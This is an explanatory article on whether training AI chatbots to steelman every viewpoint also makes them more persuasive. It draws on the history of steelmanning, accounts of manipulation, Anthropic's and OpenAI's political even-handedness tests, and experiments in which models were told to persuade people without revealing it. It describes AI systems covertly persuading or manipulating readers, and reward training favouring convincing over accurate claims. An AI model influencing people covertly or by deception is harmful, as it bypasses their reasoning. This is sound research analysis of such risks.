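# Does training AI to steelman every viewpoint also train it to persuade?

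## What steelmanning and persuasion are, and how training one could train the other

Steelmanning is stating a view in its strongest form, and faithfully enough that people who hold the view would accept the statement as theirs. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do through communication. Companies that build AI chatbots train them to steelman positions across the political and moral spectrum, so that a person who asks for the case for or against rent control gets a good one. But a good case for rent control may also persuade its reader to support it, and training a model to write such cases might make it better at changing minds in general, or more likely to try. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to steelman and then measured the model's effect on people's beliefs, so the evidence comes from studies of the separate steps between training and persuasion.

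### Where steelmanning comes from

The term "steel man" began as a joke about the straw man, a weak misrepresentation of someone's argument that is set up to be easily refuted. The earliest use listed in Word Spy's *steel man*, an entry in a dictionary of new words, is a 2003 forum post about a straw man that had grown so large it would soon turn into a steel man. By 2011 people were using the term seriously for an improved version of an opponent's position. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where the word caught on, defines steelmanning as building the strongest possible version of a view, opinion or argument.

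The idea goes back at least to the late 1950s, when the philosopher Neil Wilson gave the name "principle of charity" to a rule for working out whom a speaker means by a name. Suppose a man says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to pick the person who makes the most of these statements true, which gives Julius Caesar, even though he didn't marry Boadicea. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson extended the principle to interpreting speech in general, and in everyday argument it now means answering the most reasonable reading of what an opponent said.

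Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist and social psychologist, came to the practice through the study of conflict. In a 1960 book he borrowed an exercise from the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, which was to state an opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later condensed Rapoport's advice into four steps. A critic should first restate the target's position so well that the target says "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way", then list the points of agreement, then mention anything learned from the target, and only then criticise. Dennett remarks in *Seven Tools for Thinking* that one immediate effect is that the target becomes a receptive audience for the criticism.

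This exercise, a close ancestor of steelmanning, was a way of changing minds from the start. Rapoport presented it as one of three strategies for changing people. The other two were reward and punishment, and exposing hidden motives. The exercise was supposed to work by making people feel less threatened, because someone who has just heard their own view stated well has less to defend against, though Rogers insisted that the understanding had to be genuine.

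In a 2011 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed an Ideological Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He was responding to Paul Krugman's claim in an interview that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Krugman would join five libertarian social scientists in a chat room, where libertarian readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Caplan would take the same test among liberals. Persuasiveness is part of the standard for passing, which is being able to state opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents".

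A libertarian blogger tried the test within days by writing as a liberal, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reports that more readers thought the attempt missed than hit. The readers knew beforehand that the writer was a libertarian, which spoiled the experiment. But the blogger also blamed the failure partly on using too little aggressive rhetoric, which suggests that a writer can fail the test by getting the tone wrong as well as by misunderstanding the view.

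A steelman can also fail an Ideological Turing Test, because it may improve an argument until the people who hold it no longer recognise it. *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (Bensinger, 2022) collects complaints of this kind, including one from the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger advises focusing on the substance of what people believe rather than their jargon, and keeping steelmanning for brainstorming. A reply, *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, reverses that ranking in its title. It seems sensible to require a chatbot to give the strongest version of a view that its holders would still accept as theirs. That would rule out both replacing the real view with a cleverer one and merely repeating slogans.

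John Stuart Mill described the benefit to a reader when he wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case knows little of that." A person who has met only bad arguments for a position may reject it for a bad reason, and will be unprepared for a good one. In a comment under Caplan's post, David Friedman recalled a conversation at Harvard in 1964 with a stranger who asked how he could support Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. On issue after issue, Friedman gave an argument that the stranger had plainly never heard and could not answer, and the stranger finally asked, tactfully, whether Friedman was joking.

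Rapoport's opponent already holds the view and only hears it restated, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for the case for rent control often has no settled opinion. The same paragraph that would reassure a supporter may therefore persuade that person.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers on AI disagree about whether "persuasion" should include manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which works by deceiving them, as separate. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses the word for both, but distinguishes rationally persuasive AI, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and other trustworthy evidence, from manipulative AI, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information.

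The wider usage suits the experiments better because they typically measure how much a model changes people's opinions, whether good or bad reasons changed them. This persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion, after the conversation, between people the model argued with and a control group. If the first group ends at 58 on a 100-point scale of support for rent control and the control group at 52, the effect is 6 points.

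As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Philosophers have not agreed on a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and finds clear cases that each one misses. Nagging, for instance, can be manipulative without being hidden or deceptive.

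Two of the accounts it describes pose a problem for steelmanning in particular. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", knowing them to be bad. Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion forbid appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept. An economist who thinks rent control is foolish but writes the best case for it seems to be manipulating readers by Mills's account and violating Dowding's conditions. The economist is excused because the reader asked for the case and knows that the economist is not vouching for it.

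How much hangs on the reader's knowledge becomes clear in Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. Breakey imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna says nothing false, and sincerely believes her conclusion, but she keeps back certain true facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob into disagreeing. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, provided that Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Where he does have one, as with a salesperson or a politician, the charge fails, because the listener knows to look elsewhere for the rest of the story. (Leaving points out for lack of time is not manipulation either.)

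A chatbot is hard to fit into this scheme. A user who types "give me the best case for rent control" expects advocacy, but one who types "what does rent control do?" expects something like a reference book. Giving the second user the same text would leave them in Bob's position. Breakey's definition also requires a persuader who believes the thesis and suppresses evidence on purpose, and it is unclear what would count as either in a language model. A practical test therefore has to look at whether the text's claims are true, what is missing, and what the reader could reasonably expect.

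### Rent control, argued three ways

A tenant who has to vote on a cap on yearly rent increases might ask a chatbot for the best case in favour. A steelman would go roughly as follows. A tenant who has built a life around a flat cannot easily leave it, and the landlord knows this and can demand more at renewal than a newcomer would pay. A cap removes that advantage and insures people against losing their neighbourhood. Supporters acknowledge that caps can discourage building, but answer that the law can exempt new buildings.

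If asked for the other side, the model would explain that a rent cap helps people who already have a lease, rich or poor, and hurts people still looking for one. It would add that owners respond by selling or spending less on repairs, that tenants stay in flats that no longer suit them, and that cash help for poor tenants would do more good. A tenants' organiser and a landlords' economist should each recognise their own case in what the model writes.

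A one-sided persuasive essay could reuse nearly every sentence of the case in favour, and everything in it might be true, but its purpose would be to win the tenant's vote. It would open with whatever she cares about most, leave out the objection about new building unless answering it would help persuade her, and close by asking her to vote yes.

A manipulative message might say that her landlord has already decided to force her out, though nobody knows that, and that all her neighbours have signed the petition and will remember who didn't. The claim about the landlord deceives her with an invented fact, and the claim about the neighbours uses fear and peer pressure.

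The manipulative message is fairly easy to tell from the steelman, but the essay is harder because it shares most of its text with the steelman. The two differ in their purpose, in what they leave out and in what the reader knows about them. When a training process scores answers one at a time, the scores depend mostly on the text the two share.

### How post-training works

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. At that point it can continue an essay on rent control but has no consistent way of answering a person. Post-training is all the training after this, and it shapes how the model responds to people.

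In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. A developer collects requests and pairs each with a good answer written by a person or another model. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, so that each word of the good answer becomes a little more probable given the request and the words before it. To train steelmanning this way, a developer would need many requests to argue for a view, covering all sides of many subjects, each paired with a good answer.

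Good examples are expensive, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Developers therefore also collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any answer. In the standard version, the scores *r* of two answers A and B give the probability that a grader prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

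A has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal and about a 73% chance when its score is one point higher. The reward model is trained to produce scores that fit the choices graders made. The graders may be people, or AI models working from written criteria.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to produce strange, badly written text that still scores well.

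A reward model learns to favor whatever swayed the graders, including things that weren't in their instructions. The same weights produce all of a language model's answers, so training it on one kind of request can change its answers to another.

### Four ways steelman training could increase influence

It helps to separate capability, how well a model persuades when it tries, from propensity, how often it tries. The usual measure of propensity is the attempt rate, the share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade, successfully or not. Write *a* for the attempt rate, *e₁* for the average persuasive effect in conversations where the model tries, and *e₀* for the average effect where it does not, since an ordinary informative answer can move opinion too. The average effect per conversation is then

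a × e₁ + (1 − a) × e₀

With invented numbers, a model that tries in 2% of conversations and moves people 8 points when it does, but also moves them half a point in all the others, has an average effect of 0.16 + 0.49 = 0.65 points. Most of that comes from conversations in which it was not trying. (The sum assumes that the effects all point the same way. If a model moves some people towards rent control and others away from it, the average hides both.)

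Steelman training could raise *e₁* because steelmanning and persuading both require finding the best evidence, anticipating objections and putting points in a sensible order. But the best argument for a view may not be the one that persuades a particular audience. A libertarian's best case against rent control may rest on property rights, and a tenant who cares little for property rights would not be persuaded by it, so a persuader would choose a different argument. A model could therefore become excellent at making a case that believers endorse and no better at converting anyone else. To test the link, researchers could train one copy of a model to steelman and another for just as long on neutral explanation, then tell both to persuade. A larger effect from the steelman-trained copy would support the link, and no difference in a large sample would count against it. A correlation across models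 between steelmanning and persuading would be weak evidence, because more capable models are likely to do better at both.

Graders could also introduce persuasion more insidiously, without anyone intending to train it. Someone asked to pick the stronger of two cases for rent control has no way to measure strength and may well pick the one they found more convincing. The reward model then learns to predict how convincing a case is, and reinforcement learning trains the AI to write more convincing ones. The AI may do this with better evidence, but also with a confident tone or precise-looking figures that the grader will not check. If this were happening, graders' scores would correlate with measured changes in readers' opinions, and the most worrying sign would be scores that kept rising while accuracy fell. The link would look weak if scores instead correlated with whether holders of the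 view recognised it as theirs, and not with how much undecided readers changed their opinions.

Habit would affect *a* rather than *e₁*. A model that has written thousands of one-sided cases might slip into writing one when a user only wanted to know how a rent cap works. But fine-tuning on explicit requests also teaches the model to argue a case only when someone asks for one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the rest of the training data. One could test this by counting attempts to persuade, before and after training, in conversations where nobody asked for any. A rise would support the link and an unchanged rate would count against it, regardless of how clumsy the attempts were or how much better the model had become at arguing on request.

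Finally, a user can take an honest steelman and spread it as propaganda. The tenant who asked for the case in favour knew it was one-sided, but her neighbours may find the text on a leaflet without the label or the opposing case. In Breakey's terms, these readers again have innocent expectations, although the chatbot did nothing wrong. Steelman training has changed little if a model without it already writes equally effective leaflets for anyone who asks. The link gains support if the text, stripped of its context, shifts readers' views more than the untrained model's best effort does, and if people are in fact using steelmen in this way.

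### Reasons to expect the opposite

Training on every side might also make a model less inclined to persuade. If each case for rent control in the training data has a matching case against, the data doesn't consistently train the model to push readers toward either side. The model also practices attributing arguments to the people who hold them rather than urging them on the reader. This is a reason to expect a lower attempt rate and less slant, but a weaker reason to expect lower capability. Barristers argue for whichever side hires them, and people don't assume this makes them less persuasive. A model's propensity to persuade could fall while its capability rose, and a study that measured only one would miss the change in the other.

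Steelmanning may also make readers harder to persuade with one-sided messages, because someone who has read the strongest case on both sides has already seen a campaigner's claims and the answers to them. Researchers could test this by showing some people both cases and others only one, then giving everyone a one-sided message some days later and comparing how much their views change.

Some of them will have shifted their views just from reading the cases, before the message arrives. Caplan's post gives a reason not to count all of that shift as harm. He argues that if learning to explain a position correctly leads people almost automatically to agree with it, the position is more likely to be true. A tenant who changes her vote after reading both cases on rent control may have been persuaded legitimately.

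## How Claude and ChatGPT are trained to present every side

Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to argue almost any political position well when asked, but not to try to change people's political views unasked. The first aim could raise *e₁*, how much the model changes people's views when it tries, and the second should lower *a*, how often it tries. OpenAI has similar aims for ChatGPT. Both companies have published tests of whether their models treat political sides alike, but neither test measures whether the answers change readers' minds.

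### What Anthropic asks of Claude

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should do this well enough to pass the Ideological Turing Test, describing each side's views in a way that side "would recognize and support". Claude should also keep to the facts, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where people disagree about the evidence or the morals. It should generally avoid giving opinions or trying to persuade unless the user asks it to.

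*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and explains why arguing a case on request is compatible with honesty. Claude should not tell even white lies, or create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

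A persuasive essay uses selective emphasis almost by definition, so Claude's honesty rules have to exempt it. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions, in which Claude puts a claim forward as true in its own voice, from performative assertions, which "both speakers know" are not a direct expression of its views. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so they don't apply to a persuasive essay written at the user's request, which is performative. Claude might still add a caveat that it doesn't hold the view.

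The argument that a persuasive essay isn't dishonest depends on the reader knowing that it doesn't express Claude's own view. A neighbour who later reads the essay on a leaflet wasn't part of the conversation and may not know this. Askell and colleagues address harm to such people in a separate set of principles, which generally hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user requests, and treat harm done through another person's free choice as less serious than harm Claude does directly. An essay that a user requests and then misuses is judged more leniently on both counts.

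Askell and colleagues worry that because Claude talks to so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This worry doesn't apply to a model that argues powerfully for whatever its users already want to argue, because it wouldn't be nudging anyone towards its own views.

Anthropic also gives a reason to take seriously the idea that practice at writing persuasive essays could become a habit. In its experience, training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. For example, a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Training on one-sided cases might similarly teach a model that it is an advocate, or equally that it is a fair-minded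 explainer who can present any side well.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* on 21 January 2026 and does not appear to have announced a revision since. The live version still opened in almost the same words in late November.

### Character training

Anthropic pursues these aims partly through what it calls character training. Its staff write traits they want the model to have as first-person descriptions, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match them. Anthropic has published several political traits of the kind it has trained on since early 2024. One begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views", and also rules out writing for political advertisements or propaganda. Another is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A third is that, on subjects such as abortion and gun control,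 it isn't the model's place "to try to influence the views of the humans I'm talking with".

Most of these traits concern the model's propensity to persuade. A model that learned them well would seldom volunteer an opinion or press a user to reconsider, which is a reason to expect a low attempt rate. The trait about rhetoric is harder to interpret because it could also apply when a user has asked for an argument. The best case for a political position could presumably alter political views, so the trait's effect depends heavily on the word "unduly", which Anthropic doesn't define. If it means "by unfair methods", training would reward an honest essay however powerful it was, but if it means "too much", training would reward a less persuasive one.

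The ban on political advertising also fits poorly with Anthropic's later practice. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude was expected to help with the legitimate requests, such as those to create campaign content. Anthropic may have changed the trait by then, since it calls the process experimental and says it revises the traits regularly.

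Besides training Claude to be even-handed, Anthropic asks for this behaviour in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer service. Anthropic found that the prompt can make a substantial difference, though it isn't foolproof, so a good score obtained with it doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from training. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to use that prompt, and may configure the model to reflect their own perspective within Anthropic's usage policy.

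### The Paired Prompts test

To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same subject from opposing political perspectives and compares the answers. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and 9 types of task. The tasks include evaluating evidence, saying whether the model would support a policy, writing a story or a joke, arguing for a position, and writing a persuasive essay. Shen, Appel and colleagues (2025) released the prompts as *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* so that other developers can run the same test.

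A second model grades the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness** is whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives** is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, either by setting out its views or through qualifications such as "however" and "although".
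- **Refusals** is whether the model declines the request.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores for six models, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treated the top four as roughly level. The comparison was also imprecise because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while Gemini and GPT-5 ran without one. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of answers, and refused 5% of requests. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

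Claude could be biased when grading Claude, so Anthropic repeated the grading with other models. On individual pairs, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time about whether the answers were even-handed. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. This is decent evidence that the scores don't depend on one grader's quirks, though models trained on similar text could share a blind spot. The human agreement rate also suggests that people differ noticeably about what counts as equal treatment, which is a separate question from whether the answers persuade them.

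Scores since then have stayed high. In April 2026, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95% and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a June report on the model's testing before release, shows it scoring within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three models.

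The latest even-handedness score for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 is 99%, from a post of 14 October 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website. The site found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that run in the Anthropic pages it checked. It also tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts of its own, and two graders from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 pairs for each model. With so few pairs, those results are consistent with a score of 99% but also with one in the 80s.

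Better training may not account for all of the rise from 95% to 99%. In June, Anthropic changed how it processes some answers, which slightly altered the scores of older models too. Models also scored higher that month when they could reason at length before answering, a setting Anthropic had switched off for the main comparison in 2025.

### OpenAI's test and the federal rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, includes a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together." Under this principle, OpenAI commits to keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. The phrase "by default" allows a user to request one side, much as "unsolicited" does in Anthropic's list.

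In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI turned the principle into a test of about 500 questions. It wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. A model's reasoning and coverage of the facts should stay the same across all five versions, even if its tone changes.

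GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason. One-sided coverage is a fault only if the user has not asked for a one-sided explanation.

Each answer gets a bias score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard scored above zero. The models showed slight bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

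OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. Politics accounted for 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai in one week, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). If the same share of ChatGPT answers were political, bias would still be rare, appearing in at most about one political answer in 575.

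Much of Anthropic's test consists of requests for advocacy, and it measures whether the model helps both sides equally well. OpenAI's mostly measures whether a model slips into advocacy when someone has only asked a question, which is closer to measuring the attempt rate. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Paired requests are good at revealing unequal treatment. The Stochastic Parrot found, for instance, that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, declined the Republican version of a request for an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. That was a single request repeated ten times for each side, so it is weak evidence about the model in general.

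US procurement policy gives companies a commercial reason to care about these scores. President Trump's "woke AI" executive order demands that companies doing business with the government keep their chatbots free from political bias, according to Axios's *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Its standards are "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the Office of Management and Budget had until 20 November 2025 to tell agencies how to buy models that meet them.

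Axios also noted that the order defines bias with reference to the government's own position on contested issues, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. A model that gave the best case for and against those programmes would be even-handed by Anthropic's measure, but it is less clear that it would count as neutral under the order. Truthfulness and neutrality both concern what a model writes, so a company could probably meet the two standards with a model that was extremely persuasive on every side.

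### Equal and opposite persuasion

Suppose a model writes one essay for rent control and one against it, with equal depth and equally good evidence. Each essay moves its readers 8 points towards its side on a 100-point scale of support. The model would score as perfectly even-handed. If half the readers see each essay, every reader moves 8 points, but average opinion doesn't change because the shifts cancel out.

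Two more invented models show how little the net effect reveals:

| Model | Shift from the essay in favour | Shift from the essay against | Net effect | Average movement per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 points towards | 8 points away | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 point towards | 1 point away | 0 | 1 |
| C | 3 points towards | 1 point away | 1 point towards | 2 |

Models A and B have the same net effect, although A shifts people's views eight times as far. Model C is the only one with a slant and may well be the only one to score lower on even-handedness, but it shifts its readers' views a quarter as far as A does.

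The net effect is no longer zero when people choose which essay to read. If four in five people ask model A for the case in favour, average opinion among its readers shifts 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.8 points towards rent control, even though the model treats both sides identically. If people instead ask for the side they already lean towards, the essays move their opinions further apart. Supporters who start at an average of 60 finish at 68, opponents who start at 40 finish at 32, and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 36.

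None of this makes the essays wrong. The readers asked for them, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. But no one can tell model A from model B by their even-handedness scores, and anyone worried about influence would want to know which one they had.

The measure of opposing perspectives doesn't capture persuasiveness, because a persuasive writer will often raise an objection in order to answer it, and a grader could well count that as acknowledging the other side. Persuasiveness comes into the grading in one place, an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* that compares the graders on a sample of 250 prompts. Claude marked down some pairs in which one answer was notably clearer and more persuasive than the other, while GPT-5 sometimes let such pairs pass. The graders inferred persuasiveness from the depth of the argument, the evidence and the presentation,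 without testing the answers on readers. Claude also penalised only the difference between the two answers, so two extremely persuasive essays would pass if they were equally matched.

Anthropic also acknowledges that the prompts are mostly about US politics, that every topic counts equally however much the public cares about it, and that the model gives a single answer to a short request, whereas a real user can argue back for an hour. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers are true. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. This error rate is compatible with Claude's scores of 95% and 96% the month before, because a model can be equally inaccurate about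 both parties.

A good score for even-handedness doesn't guarantee that a model resists misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 but worse at handling conversations about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to manipulate opinion.

The persuasive tasks also differ from most of what people ask. In the week it analysed before the midterms, Anthropic found that people mostly wanted information, such as where candidates stood, and that only about 0.01% of US conversations included a request to say whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day, and that information was still the main request. However, people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when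 the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure. A slanted answer could matter a good deal in these contests, because a voter who has never heard of either judge has little other information to check it against. A rent control measure would fall into this group.

The refusal measure puts some pressure on developers to make models more willing to argue for a side. Anthropic counts a lower refusal rate as better, including on requests for persuasive essays. There are good reasons for this, since a model that argues for only one party is biased, and one that refuses everybody can't help a student prepare for a debate. But a model that declined to write political persuasion for anyone, as the trait about rhetoric might suggest it should, would score worse on this measure than one that wrote it for everyone. And if one essay in a pair is weaker, the obvious way to raise the even-handedness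 score is to strengthen it.

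## Which kinds of training made 19 models more persuasive

Finding out how far a model shifts its readers' opinions takes an experiment on people, because even-handedness scores don't measure this. In the largest such experiment when it was published, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 19 language models and trained some of them to persuade, using two different methods (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Science, December 2025). They didn't train any model to steelman, but a developer could use either method to do so, and the two had very different effects.

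### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In total, 42,357 people took part 76,977 times. Each time, they got one of 707 political positions, such as that the UK should lift the two-child cap on benefits, or that police should be able to use live facial recognition in public. They rated on a 100-point scale whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. They then explained their view in writing, talked to a model by text for two to ten turns (seven turns and nine minutes on average), and answered the same questions again. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as cats or working from home.

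The researchers told each model to persuade the participant to support the position, to push existing supporters further the same way, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The results therefore concern *e₁*, the effect of a model that is trying to persuade, and don't measure *a*, how often a model tries without being told to. Unlike a person who asks for a steelman, these participants hadn't requested advocacy and the model didn't tell them they were getting it, which puts them closer to Bob in Breakey's example. Readers who know that a text is one-sided may discount it, so the same arguments may shift them less.

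Without any special training in persuasion, the commercial models from OpenAI and xAI moved opinion by 8 to 12 points, while the smallest open model moved it by about 1. The researchers also tested single messages, the form a steelman usually takes. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, compared with 8.8 for a conversation with the same model. Most of the conversation's advantage had gone a month later, when the message's effect had fallen to 3.0 points and the conversation's to 3.2.

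The participants weren't a representative sample of the UK, but weighting the main results by age, sex and education hardly changed them. The fact that participants were paid may matter more, because it is unclear how many people would otherwise choose to spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot.

### Imitating success and selecting for it

In the second experiment, the researchers applied both kinds of persuasion training to two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B (8 billion and 405 billion weights). Both models had already received the same general conversation training on 100,000 ordinary dialogues.

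The first method was supervised fine-tuning on the most successful of the researchers' earlier conversations. After discarding conversations with the weakest models, the researchers predicted each participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue and facts such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants finished furthest above the prediction, and fine-tuned each Llama model to imitate 9,270 of them.

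For the second method, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations, including both successes and failures. It learned to predict from part of a conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. It also learned to predict other things, such as the participant's next message and their rating of the conversation, which kept it from fitting the data too closely. At every turn of a live conversation, the Llama model wrote 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the top one. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method doesn't change the Llama model's weights.

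These were the persuasive effects, in points:

| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, imitation added 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.69. It may have helped a little, but a benefit close to the reward model's 2.32 points is very unlikely. When the reward model selected its replies, the smaller Llama, which can run on a good laptop, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation also raised the share of claims that were accurate by 4.9 percentage points, while the reward model lowered it by 2.2.

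Imitation probably did so little partly because the data were noisy. One person's change of opinion is a poor measure of how persuasive a conversation was, because people also answer differently when they are distracted or misread the question. Many of the conversations counted as successes must have been ordinary ones with a receptive participant. A model trained to imitate the successes copies these too and has no failures for comparison, whereas the reward model learned from both successes and failures and could average out much of the noise.

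Selection can also reach replies that are better than the model's usual ones. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring one is roughly

c × ρ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the replies' actual persuasiveness, and ρ is the correlation between that persuasiveness and the reward model's scores. The number c increases with the number of replies, and is about 1.6 for 12 replies and 1.9 for 20. If a model's replies are much alike, σ is small and choosing among them gains little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this is why the reward model added only 0.63 points on average to the commercial models, whose developers' training may have made their replies more uniform.

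Imitation raised accuracy, possibly because the Llama models picked up some of GPT-4o's caution about facts along with its style. Most of the conversations eligible for imitation were GPT-4o's, and 85% of its claims in the first experiment were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama.

### Training a steelman by imitation or by reward

Hackenburg's result would be mildly reassuring if a developer trained steelmanning purely by imitation. Training on thousands of examples chosen because they had changed people's minds made the models barely more persuasive, so training on examples chosen for being fair to a view might do even less.

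Training by reward is more worrying, though the experiment doesn't settle how much more. Hackenburg's reward model learned from measured changes of opinion, while a steelman reward model would learn from graders' choices of the stronger of two cases. Those choices would presumably be a worse guide to what changes minds, so ρ would be lower. But the effect disappears only if ρ is close to zero, and reinforcement learning can push a model much further than choosing among 12 replies can. A developer could test this by having the steelman reward model score some of these conversations and checking whether its scores correlate with how far the participants' opinions moved.

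A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, including statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny. Training a model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on opinion by 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, to favour the one that had persuaded more people or changed their opinions more. This added just 0.03 standard deviations.

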